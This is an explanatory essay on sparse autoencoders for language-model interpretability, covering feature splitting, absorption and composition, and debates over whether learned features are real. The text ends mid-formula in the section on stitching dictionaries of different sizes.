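# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders and whether neural network features are real

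## How a sparse autoencoder works and what dictionary size changes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. The SAE reconstructs each snapshot of that activity using only a few of its many units. Many of these units match something a person can name. For example, one may be active almost only on text in Arabic script. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts that people can understand individually.

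The analyst decides how long the list is. When researchers train a longer list on the same network, they find some new units, but they also find that several narrower units have replaced a broad unit from the shorter list. They call this feature splitting. Because the list changes with a setting that the analyst picks, the units may reflect the setting more than the network. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) described splitting and asked whether models are "in some fundamental sense composed of features" or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They took no side, although they thought it suggestive that similar units turned up in two networks trained from different random starting points.

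A *latent* is one learned unit of an SAE, while a *feature* is a property that the network itself represents and that a latent is supposed to pick out. Many papers use "feature" for both, which assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether latents match the network's features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "latent" for SAE units for this reason.

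### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers, called an *activation*. An activation of *n* numbers is a point in a space of *n* dimensions, and a direction in that space is a particular mix of those numbers. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, and researchers hoped each neuron would stand for one thing.

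Neurons in language models seldom respond to only one kind of input. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*, and an observer who knows only that it is active can infer very little about the text.

The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea its standard form. In this account, a feature corresponds to a direction spread over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Features whose directions overlap interfere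 with each other, so when one is active, the others appear slightly active too. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, they are rarely active together and interference is low.

In a small example from Shi and colleagues, a layer has only one number, *h*, to represent two features, each either present (1) or absent (0). *h* equals the first feature minus the second, so a positive *h* means the first is present and a negative *h* means the second is. The code fails only when both are present, because *h* is then 0, just as when both are absent. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of inputs, both are present in one input in 10,000. Recovering the features this way requires a nonlinear step that treats positive and negative values separately. A linear formula recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

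Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such codes. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Because they had built the data from five known features, Elhage and colleagues could describe superposition as the "ground truth" of the toy model, rather than just a useful interpretation of it. They said it was very unclear what carries over to real networks.

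Nobody has such a list of known features for a language model. Polysemantic neurons do not prove that features overlap, either. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features at right angles are rotated by 45 degrees, every neuron responds to both, even though the features still do not overlap.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Behind superposition stands a more basic assumption, the *linear representation hypothesis*. It holds that a network represents features as directions in activation space and that these directions add up to form the activation. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, and their directions are $W_1$ and $W_2$, the activation is

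$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2$$

and further features add further terms. The familiar illustration comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if royalty and gender each had a direction. The hypothesis does not require the features themselves to be simple. Whether a passage is sarcastic may depend on the text in a complicated way. Only the last step, from features to activation, has to be a sum.

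A feature is harder to define, and Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, would be too broad, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two. The second, any property that humans understand, would be too narrow, because a network that predicts how proteins fold might use chemical structure that no one has yet described. They settled loosely on the third, properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and conceded that it is slightly circular. Researchers still have the intuition that some directions are features and others are mixtures, but they have no agreed test for telling them apart.

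### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If the hypothesis is right, the task is to find the directions from the activations alone. An SAE does so in two steps, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write as follows. The *encoder* takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ of *n* numbers and computes *m* coefficients, one for each latent:

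$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}})$$

Each latent has its own row of weights in $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}$ and its own offset in $\mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}$. The weights measure how well the activation matches a pattern. The function $\sigma$ turns weak matches into exact zeros. In the original design, $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with 0. A latent is active on an input if its coefficient is above zero.

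The *decoder* then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the *decoder direction* of latent *i*, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how much of that vector it adds. The formula has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, with the SAE's latents in place of the network's features.

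Training adjusts all the weights to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible over a large collection of activations:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version is the *reconstruction error*. Minimizing this error favors accuracy, but an SAE with *n* or more latents could rebuild activations accurately by switching on a great many latents each time, in meaningless combinations. The remaining term, the *sparsity penalty*, discourages this. The form used here, the L1 penalty, adds up the coefficients, so it favors describing each activation with few latents and small coefficients. The number $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

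With an L1 penalty alone, an SAE could double the length of a decoder direction and halve its coefficient, which would halve the penalty on that coefficient without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every decoder direction at length 1. Among later designs, a TopK SAE drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the *k* largest coefficients on each input. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a learned threshold and penalises the number of active latents instead of the size of their coefficients.

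The loss does not depend on human concepts or on what the language model later does with the activation. An SAE learns whatever directions let it reconstruct the activations accurately with few active latents. Because the loss ignores a latent's effects on the model's output, Bricken and colleagues could use those effects as an independent check.

### Which settings the analyst chooses

Training sets the encoder weights, the decoder directions and the offsets. The analyst chooses nearly everything else: the layer to study, the text to run through the model, the form of the penalty, the value of $\lambda$ or *k*, and the *dictionary size*, which is the number of latents *m*. The language model's architecture fixes *n* but not *m*, so Bricken and colleagues could train SAEs on one layer of 512 neurons with dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072.

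Analysts measure sparsity by *L0*, the average number of latents active on an input. They can set L0 directly with TopK, but with an L1 penalty they set $\lambda$, and L0 results from training. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, keeping the penalty fixed and doubling the dictionary size from 768 latents up to 98,304. L0 rose from 35 to about 42 at 3,072 latents, then stayed between 42 and 44. Reconstruction error fell with every doubling, from 2.72 to 1.14 overall. Most of the drop came early, with the first doubling reducing the error by 0.50 and the last by 0.07.

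A larger dictionary described each activation more accurately with roughly the same number of active latents. The error kept falling throughout this range, and no size stood out as the right one. Shi and colleagues therefore treat dictionary size as a choice, distinct from the unknown number of features in the network. Researchers have trained a dictionary of 34 million latents on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Roughly 12 million of those latents were ever active, and neither figure is a count of the model's features.

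Three kinds of change complicate comparisons between small and large dictionaries. In *feature splitting*, several narrower latents in the larger SAE replace one broad latent in the smaller SAE. For example, three more specialised latents replace a single latent for base64 text (binary data written in letters and digits). In *feature absorption*, a broad latent is inactive on some cases it should cover because a narrower latent represents them instead. An "animal" latent might be active on cats and horses but not on dogs, because a "dog" latent represents both "dog" and "animal". In *composition*, one latent in the larger SAE represents a combination of properties that the smaller SAE represents separately.

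### Three colours and three shapes

Composition is the easiest of these to follow in numbers, and Leask and colleagues offer a simple setting for it. Every input shows one shape in one colour. The colour is red, green or blue, and the shape is a circle, a square or a triangle. Suppose that the network has one direction for each colour and one for each shape, that all six directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and that the activation is the sum of the two that apply. For a blue square,

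$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{d}_{\text{blue}} + \mathbf{d}_{\text{square}}$$

An SAE with six latents can learn exactly these six directions. For a blue square, the "blue" and "square" latents each have coefficient 1 and the other four are zero. The reconstruction is perfect, L0 is 2, and the L1 penalty is $(1 + 1)\lambda = 2\lambda$.

An SAE with nine latents can do something else and give each coloured shape a latent of its own. The activation for a blue square has length $\sqrt{2}$, by Pythagoras, and decoder directions must have length 1, so the "blue square" latent gets the direction

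$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{blue square}} = \frac{\mathbf{d}_{\text{blue}} + \mathbf{d}_{\text{square}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and needs a coefficient of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, to rebuild the activation. The reconstruction is again perfect. L0 has fallen from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty from 2 to about 1.41, a saving of 29%.

An ordinary encoder can produce these coefficients. For example, the "blue square" latent can have encoder weights $\sqrt{2}\,(\mathbf{d}_{\text{blue}} + \mathbf{d}_{\text{square}})$ and an offset of $-\sqrt{2}$. A blue square then scores $2\sqrt{2} - \sqrt{2} = \sqrt{2}$, as required. A blue circle matches only on colour and scores 0. A red circle scores below 0, and the ReLU sets it to 0.

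The nine latents therefore have a lower loss than the six, even if colour and shape are statistically independent. Other ways of enforcing sparsity also favour the nine. A penalty on the number of active latents is half as large with the nine as with the six. A TopK SAE with *k* set to 1 can rebuild only the colour or only the shape from the six latents, which leaves a squared error of 1, but it makes no error with the nine.

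What holds composition back is room. Six latents cannot cover nine combinations one by one, and the shortage gets worse quickly: ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents if the SAE represents them separately and 100 if it represents them jointly. An analyst who enlarges the dictionary supplies the room. The loss charges for every active latent but makes no charge for the length of the list, so an SAE pays nothing for using it. (Hierarchies, in which one property implies another, create a related incentive towards absorption.)

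The change from six latents to nine can also be correctly described as either splitting or composition. The "blue" latent splits into "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle", while the new "blue square" latent is a composition of "blue" and "square". Bricken and colleagues found the same pattern in a real model, where latents from a small dictionary both split and merged in a larger one, so the relations between them did not form a tree.

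The six directions in the example are the features only by stipulation. A network designed from nine directions, one per coloured shape and placed at the same angles, would produce the same nine activations. The linear representation hypothesis fits both lists, since each activation is a weighted sum of directions from either one. Elhage and colleagues had noted that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features". A trained network has no designer's list to consult, which leaves open whether its features are the six, the nine, both or neither.

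## The argument from feature splitting against realism

Someone who calls features real may be making any of five claims, which the coloured shapes can illustrate. The weakest is *existence*, which means that the network represents at least some properties, perhaps blue, and that some latents pick them out. *Uniqueness* is stronger and means that only one list of features is correct, so the list of six directions and the list of nine cannot both be. *Completeness* means that a full account of how the network works needs nothing beyond the list. *Atomicity* means that no feature on the list divides into simpler ones, which rules out "blue square" if "blue" and "square" are features. *Use* means that the features play a part in the network's computation. An SAE might recover "blue" from the activations of a network that never uses colour, in which case "blue" would describe the activations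 correctly but play no part in the computation.

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A realist can drop all three requirements and still hold that some features exist and that the network uses them.

We can test both whether a feature exists and whether the network uses it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adopt three conditions from Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property such as blue. First, the pattern must carry information about whether the input is blue. Second, removing that information must make the network worse at its task. Third, copying the information from a blue input into the processing of a red one must make the network more likely to treat the red one as blue, because a representation must be able to misrepresent.

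The word "feature" is also ambiguous. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use it both for a component inside the network and for a property of the input. Philosophers call the component the *vehicle* and the property its *content*. Splitting raises doubts about both. The network may have one direction for blue or three, and such a direction may stand for blue or for blue squares.

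### Where realists have claimed more than existence

Bricken and colleagues took no side on whether features are real, but they conjectured that a large enough SAE would find the "true features". If they are right, splitting is consistent with realism: as the dictionary grows, broad latents split into narrower ones until it has room for every true feature.

Other researchers have also used phrases that take the uniqueness of features for granted. Williams and colleagues quote a 2024 review in which Bereska and Gavves describe the goal as "the true, disentangled features", and a 2025 survey in which Sharkey and colleagues write of "carving neural networks at their joints".

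In 2024 Lewis Smith, a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, described the most ambitious form of realism to criticise it. He called it the *strong feature hypothesis*, and later also "SAE realism". It makes two claims. The first is a strong reading of the linear representation hypothesis, that the network's whole computation consists of operations on directions in activation space. (The weak reading, which Smith thought was well supported, is only that networks represent many things as directions.) The second is that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. Either claim could be true without the other. A network might compute entirely with directions that mean nothing to people, or it might represent familiar concepts in some other format. If both claims are true, a long enough list of features completely describes the network.

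Smith was unsure how many people would defend this view, but he thought research plans depended on it. One plan was to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe, which can guarantee safety only if the list is complete. Anthropic's researchers had also speculated that Claude 3 Sonnet might have orders of magnitude more features than their largest dictionary had latents. Smith attributed such estimates to models reciting facts for which nobody had found a latent. The inference works only if a network must have a separate direction for each fact it can recite.

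He argued against atomicity by asking whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler or less simple than "dog". He doubted that the world comes with a natural division into simple concepts for a network to copy. He also argued against the hope that larger dictionaries approach the truth, citing an observation by Leo Gao of OpenAI that an SAE with no limit on its size could give every data point its own latent. Such an SAE would reconstruct its training data perfectly without explaining anything.

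Smith's objection to completeness draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A chess program may store an explicit picture of the board, but it must also use that picture to choose a move. If using one stored representation always required consulting another, the explanation would never end. At some point the system must simply behave in the right way, with no stored rule about how knights move. In Smith's example, if the chess program AlphaZero ranks one move above another because of a search 200 moves deep, there may be no explicit reason stored anywhere, short of the search as a whole, so a catalogue of features would miss the reason.

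Smith also questioned whether a latent has a single meaning. In small language models, he had found latents that helped a circuit (a group of connected components that performs one task) track whether a noun was singular or plural. The text that activated these latents most strongly suggested a narrower role. Researchers studying splitting usually judge whether a latent is narrow by the text that activates it, so they could call latents like these specialised even though their role in the circuit is general.

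In a later review of his own essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong. He now thought the regress had always refuted versions that give each feature a meaning, because if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must explain how the feature understands the concept. He found it more defensible to say that directions are the network's main internal format without specifying what they mean, though he doubted that claim too. He judged that far fewer researchers held the strong view by then.

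The regress is less damaging to the weaker claims. It proves that some steps in a computation are not lookups of stored meanings. A realist can accept this and say that a direction stands for blue because of what activates it and what later layers do with it, which doesn't require anything inside the direction to understand anything. So the regress counts against completeness but leaves open whether a network has and uses a direction for blue.

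### The argument in four steps

Smith's objections would apply even if every SAE produced the same latents. Feature splitting supports a separate argument:

1. Which latents an SAE learns depends on the dictionary size, which the analyst chooses.
2. Nothing in the network favours one dictionary size over another.
3. What belongs to the network does not depend on the analyst's settings.
4. Therefore the latents are *analyst-relative*: they hold only given the analyst's choice, and they do not belong to the network.

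The conclusion that no latent picks out a feature does not follow from the premises. Dictionary size determines which latents appear on the list, but what a latent picks out may not depend on dictionary size. Similarly, the scale of a map determines which villages appear on it, but the villages do not depend on the mapmaker. To reach its conclusion, the argument needs another assumption, for example that dictionaries of different sizes are incompatible, so at most one can be right. Without such an assumption, the argument shows only that no list of latents is uniquely correct, not that features don't exist.

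How much feature splitting weakens the case for realism depends on how the latents change with dictionary size. If a larger dictionary kept every old latent and added new ones, the smaller dictionary would be incomplete but otherwise correct. If new latents replace old ones, that is stronger evidence against a unique set of features. Researchers can test this by comparing dictionaries of different sizes, including through stitching experiments, which move latents from one SAE into another. They also need to train several SAEs of the same size from different random starting points, because otherwise they could mistake an effect of chance for an effect of size.

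The premise that nothing in the network favours one dictionary size matters for completeness and atomicity, because if every dictionary can split further, no list of features is complete and no latent is known to be indivisible. But the premise could be false. Smith noted that the strong hypothesis seems to predict that at some size a well-tuned SAE settles on the network's own features, perhaps with an abrupt change in the curves of performance against size. He knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. A theory of what makes a feature atomic might also give a reason to prefer one list, and researchers could test the theory on artificial data whose features they chose.

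Few realists would deny that whatever belongs to the network is independent of the analyst's settings, since that is close to what "belongs to" means. If latents fail to meet this standard, they cast doubt on the claims that features exist in the network and that the network uses them. One test is to train SAEs on a network with random weights. If the latents look just as good, they reflect the text and the training objective more than anything the network has learned. Another is to change the activations along a decoder direction and see whether the output changes as the latent's label predicts. If a broad latent passes this test and its narrower replacements fail, one level of detail does fit the network better than the other.

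### Three replies

A realist who wants to keep uniqueness can treat a small dictionary as a low-resolution instrument. A weak telescope shows one point of light where a stronger one shows two stars, but the number of stars does not depend on the telescope. On this view, larger dictionaries are better than smaller ones because they reveal more detail. This fits the conjecture about true features. If it is right, larger dictionaries should split the features found with smaller ones without rearranging them, and the splitting should eventually stop.

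Composition is a problem for this reply because the nine coloured shapes recombine the six directions without adding any detail. Gao's limiting case is another problem, because the largest dictionary just lists its inputs. The reply therefore needs an independent reason to stop enlarging the dictionary.

Alternatively, the realist can attribute the splitting to the SAE rather than the network. In the example of the coloured shapes, an SAE with enough room learns the nine latents even if the network was built from the six features. Its latents are then analyst-relative, as the argument concludes, but the network's features need not be. This reply is strong wherever researchers can show that the SAE's objective causes the splitting. But realists had pointed to the many interpretable latents in SAEs as evidence that features exist, and that evidence is weaker if latents can differ from features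 this easily.

Williams and colleagues argue that splitting is a problem only for those who expect one dictionary to give the single correct decomposition, and that other sciences don't depend on having one. A biologist can treat the firing of a neuron as one step in a larger mechanism, or explain the firing itself by how ion channels open and close, and neither description is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues propose judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, so different decompositions may be best for different purposes.

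The biological comparison is imperfect. Ion channels are parts of neurons, and biologists can explain how these parts make neurons fire. Two dictionaries describe the same activations at the same layer, but neither dictionary's features are parts of the other's. The pluralist must also explain what would make a decomposition incorrect, since otherwise any list of directions would count. Dennett's theory of real patterns is an attempt to explain this.

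### The no-miracles argument

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's positive argument for realism adapts the *no-miracles argument*, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam used to defend the reality of the things that scientific theories describe. Nobody has seen an electron with the naked eye, yet theories about electrons make accurate predictions in new cases. If those theories were far from the truth, their success would be a miracle. It is more reasonable to conclude that they are approximately true and that electrons exist.

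Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning twice. They first compare a trained network to a theory, since it condenses its training data and makes predictions about new data. Its success would be a miracle if its internal representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They conclude that the network contains an *ur-explanation*, an idealised explanation of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They then apply the reasoning to a researcher's proposed explanation. If it predicts the activations at each layer as well as the final output, and those activations meet Harding's conditions, this success would be a miracle unless the proposed explanation roughly matched the ur-explanation. They conclude that "we ought to be realists about features, as variables of computation". They add that the ur-explanation is unique.

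The argument runs into difficulty when several explanations succeed. In the example of the coloured shapes, the dictionaries of six and nine latents both rebuild every activation perfectly. Call this joint success *S*, and compare the hypothesis that the network's features are the six with the hypothesis that they are the nine. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{six} \mid S)}{P(\text{nine} \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid \text{six})}{P(S \mid \text{nine})} \times \frac{P(\text{six})}{P(\text{nine})}$$

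*S* is certain under both hypotheses, so the middle fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. The success may be good evidence that the activations have some structure that both dictionaries capture, but it is not evidence for one dictionary over the other.

Success in new cases can be better evidence. Suppose that the SAEs' training data contained no blue squares. Six latents for colours and shapes could still reconstruct the activation for a blue square exactly, but latents for the eight other coloured shapes could not. Each of those eight would add a wrong colour or shape, and coefficients cannot be negative, so no latent could cancel the error. The SAE with one latent per data point fails the same test. An analyst who wants to use the no-miracles argument against splitting should therefore look for predictions on which dictionaries disagree, because low error on familiar kinds of text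 is not enough.

The no-miracles argument also depends on SAEs being extraordinarily successful, which is doubtful. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a collection of short forum posts, Bushnaq estimated that when a language model's activations at one layer are replaced with an SAE's reconstruction, the model usually predicts text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The best result he knew of, from an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4, was about a tenth. Published scores often look far better because they compare using the SAE with setting the layer's output to zero, which damages the model far more. If a model's prediction loss is normally 2, rises to 3 with the SAE in place, and rises to 13 with the output set to zero, the SAE has recovered 10 of the 11 points, or 91%, even though the model has become much worse. Bushnaq's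 figures are rough extrapolations, and later SAEs may do better.

Even such success would not show that a description is unique. Two descriptions can both be approximately true, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and purposes. They endorse Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. They also note that using an SAE commits the analyst to assuming that features are sparse and linearly represented. A network may have one underlying explanation that people can describe at many scales, but a complete record of its calculations is also unique, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that such a record explains very little. The dispute is over whether the condensed description in terms of features is unique too, since feature splitting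 does not challenge the uniqueness of the complete record.

### Features of the activations and features of the network

Even if SAEs of every size produced the same list of latents, those latents might describe the activations without being anything that the network uses. One illustration, from an online discussion of SAEs, is an imaginary network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers process the words and set fifty variables, such as furriness, size and tail length. Its next thirty layers draw the picture from those variables by geometry alone.

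An analyst who trains an SAE on the later layers, using requests for many different animals, may well find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant". A larger dictionary may add "fat giraffe". These latents would be interpretable and match the requests, but nothing in the later layers treats giraffes as a kind. If someone set the fifty variables by hand to describe a unicorn, the network would draw one, even if no unicorn had appeared in training. An explanation in terms of the fifty variables would predict this, unlike one in terms of known animals.

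The mismatch arises because an SAE's sparsity penalty favours units that are seldom active together, such as one latent per animal. Variables that combine freely, such as temperature and volume in physics, are useful in a computation, but many of them can have substantial values at once.

Another participant in the discussion replied that a language model differs from the drawing network because it performs a vast number of tasks but only a few on any one input. Even variables that combine freely within a task are therefore inactive most of the time. Training also favours keeping the fifty attributes when an SAE has limited room, because a thousand animal latents would use up space that other tasks need. This is a good defence of small dictionaries, but it weakens as the dictionary grows and has more room for the animal latents.

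Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* states the worry in general terms. Methods that decompose one layer's activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations, which help explain the activations' statistical structure, rather than features of the model, which the model's own computations use. In the discussion under the paper, its authors denied that SAEs always merge properties into combinations. If three colours and three shapes were present at once, separate latents would need six active units, while pair latents that are active whenever both members are present would need nine. Sparsity would then favour the separate latents. But the network might be using the pairs, since it need not compute with the sparsest set.

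A critic answered that the choice hardly matters, because if "red square" and "red circle" cover every red thing, an analyst can add up their effects to get the effect of "red". The reply was that the same defence would work for single neurons, since every direction in activation space is some combination of neurons, yet researchers turned to SAEs because neurons were so hard to interpret. The critic still saw a difference, because a person can recognise "red square" but can't make much sense of a list of neurons. That is a reason to value SAEs as a translation into human concepts, but it does not establish which concepts the network uses.

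The drawing network has a correct list of features, the fifty attributes, but Bushnaq describes a language model for which no single list is adequate. This model has directions for a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional activation space, and each animal's direction is a particular mixture of fifty attribute directions. The model uses both kinds of direction as features. Some circuits use the animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants, and others use the attribute directions, for instance to infer that a furry animal may trouble people with allergies.

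The animal features alone add up to the activation $\mathbf{a}$, and so do the attribute features alone, so an analyst who tries to write the activation as the sum of all the features gets $2\mathbf{a}$. If the analyst keeps only the animal features, a circuit that reads size appears to have a thousand small connections, one from each animal. Keeping only the attribute features makes a circuit that stores a fact about elephants appear to have fifty connections. Halving all the coefficients corrects the sum, but then every circuit appears to take half its input from animals and half from attributes.

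One commenter objected that the attributes are the true units, because the model cannot represent an elephant apart from its attributes. Bushnaq answered that neurons are basic units in the same sense. The elephant direction is special because circuits read it, and an analyst who leaves it out will find those circuits very hard to recognise.

Bushnaq's model is hypothetical, but he expects real cases to be common because he sees little reason for the many circuits in a language model to share one list of features. If he is right, two dictionaries can differ because each contains some of the features the network uses and neither can contain them all in usable form. That would refute the assumption that different dictionaries are competing accounts, and the conjecture that one large enough dictionary holds the true features. Bushnaq instead proposes finding the separate circuits first, then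 inferring the features from the directions those circuits read and write.

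## Comparisons between dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers who train SAEs of several sizes on the same activations find that a larger dictionary keeps some of the smaller one's latents, divides or regroups others, and adds new ones. All of these often occur in the same pair of dictionaries.

### One base64 latent becomes three

The best-known example of splitting comes from Bricken and colleagues, who compared dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents for the same layer. The smallest has one latent for base64 text, which seems to be active on every base64 token. The middle one has three, which together cover about the same text. One responds more strongly to letters and another to digits. The researchers struggled to interpret the third until they noticed that it responds strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. This latent is active on base64 that encodes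 readable ASCII characters. The examples that activated it most strongly contained strings that decoded into such characters, and the top examples for the other two latents did not. The largest dictionary has many more base64 latents.

The letter and digit latents also affect the model's predictions differently. Both make further base64 tokens more likely, but the digit latent raises the probability of another digit much less. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is probably the cause. It merges neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token rarely follows another, and separating the two cases helps the network predict the next token. Latents for technical writing show a similar pattern. In the smallest dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose makes "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem" more likely. Its narrower successors include one for machine learning text,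 which makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and one for abstract algebra, which does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup".

These differences suggest that the narrower latents track distinctions that affect the network's predictions. They are weaker evidence that the network has a separate feature for each kind of text. Activations on machine learning text differ from activations on algebra text, so a direction that summarises either group will favour words typical of that group, even if the network has no separate feature for it.

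Bricken and colleagues also placed the decoder directions from all three dictionaries on one two-dimensional map, using an algorithm (UMAP) that tries to keep neighbouring vectors close together. The latents for base64 fell into one cluster and those for Arabic script into another. Bricken and colleagues took this to mean that the network's true features come in tight groups, and that a small dictionary covers each group with a single, more general latent. In that case, a small dictionary is a summary of a larger one, and finding the "correct" number of latents is less important than it seems.

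The clusters fit this account, but they also fit composition. In the coloured-shapes example, the directions for "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each other and about 0.71 with "blue". (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) They would therefore cluster around "blue" even in a network that represents colour and shape separately.

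Days of the week show how a broad latent can be a summary. In the discussion under a 2024 forum post, Bussmann and Leask (2024), in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, reported that a single weekday latent in a dictionary of 768 latents for GPT-2 Small becomes separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in one of 49,152. The broad latent's direction is close to the average of the directions for the single days. Suppose that it is exactly the average, and write the direction for day *i* as

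$$\mathbf{d}_i = \mathbf{w} + \mathbf{e}_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{7} \mathbf{e}_i = \mathbf{0}$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ is the part that the activations for the seven days share, and $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the part that distinguishes day $i$ from the others. The small dictionary reconstructs $\mathbf{w}$ and leaves $\mathbf{e}_i$ as error, while the large one reconstructs both. The larger dictionary is more precise, but the smaller one correctly represents what the seven activations have in common.

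### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

Larger dictionaries also contain latents for concepts that have no matching latent in smaller ones. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. A "San Francisco" latent in the smallest SAE corresponded to two latents in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake latents close to these, but none of the nearest latents in the smallest seemed related to earthquakes.

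The researchers tested which concepts get their own latent by giving the model a phrase naming each concept and taking the five latents most active on the phrase's last token. A language model described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. Chemical elements that are common in text almost always had their own latent, while rare ones did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer elements, and the pattern was the same for cities, animals and foods.

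In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that are ever active). The smallest dictionary had about 1 million live latents and the largest about 12 million, so this cutoff fell from roughly one mention per million tokens to one per 12 million. Templeton and colleagues plotted this chance against concept frequency for all three dictionaries, and the curves nearly coincided when rescaled by the number of live latents. If this pattern continues, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

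This supports the comparison of an SAE with a telescope, since a more powerful instrument predictably reveals rarer things. But the curve has no natural end, because there is always a rarer concept. The researchers also could not tell whether a concept must be common in Claude's training text to get a latent, or only in the SAE's, because the two texts were very similar. If the SAE's text is what matters, the analyst can determine which concepts get latents by choosing the text as well as the dictionary size.

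Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They concluded that the model probably has many more features than they had found. But they noted that a concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction, because several latents can identify it together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. The model may therefore have no separate feature for a borough that lacks a latent.

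Later work has sometimes dropped this qualification. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, cites Templeton and colleagues when it states that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has true features. This assumes that there is a definite number of true features, which is part of what realists and their critics dispute.

Small dictionaries have similar gaps in other models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested whether SAEs could detect correlations planted in a collection of texts. A dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with roughly 2 billion parameters, detected none of them, probably because it often lacked the relevant latents. For instance, no latent had a label containing "Croatian" or "Slavic". The test relied on existing labels, however, so a suitable latent may have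 been present but poorly labeled. In a separate test of document retrieval, dictionary size had a larger effect than the size of the language model.

### Stitching one dictionary into another

Leask and colleagues devised a method for separating what is new in a larger dictionary from what is a finer version of the smaller one. A list of examples cannot show how much there is of each. They wanted to know whether SAEs find canonical units, which must be unique, complete and atomic. They used their eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

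The method, *SAE stitching*, relies on the fact that an SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent. An analyst can take a latent from a larger SAE, calculate its coefficient with the larger SAE's encoder, and add its term to the smaller SAE's reconstruction. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be what the smaller SAE has failed to reconstruct on some input. If the added latent has coefficient $f$ and a decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ of length 1, the squared error changes by

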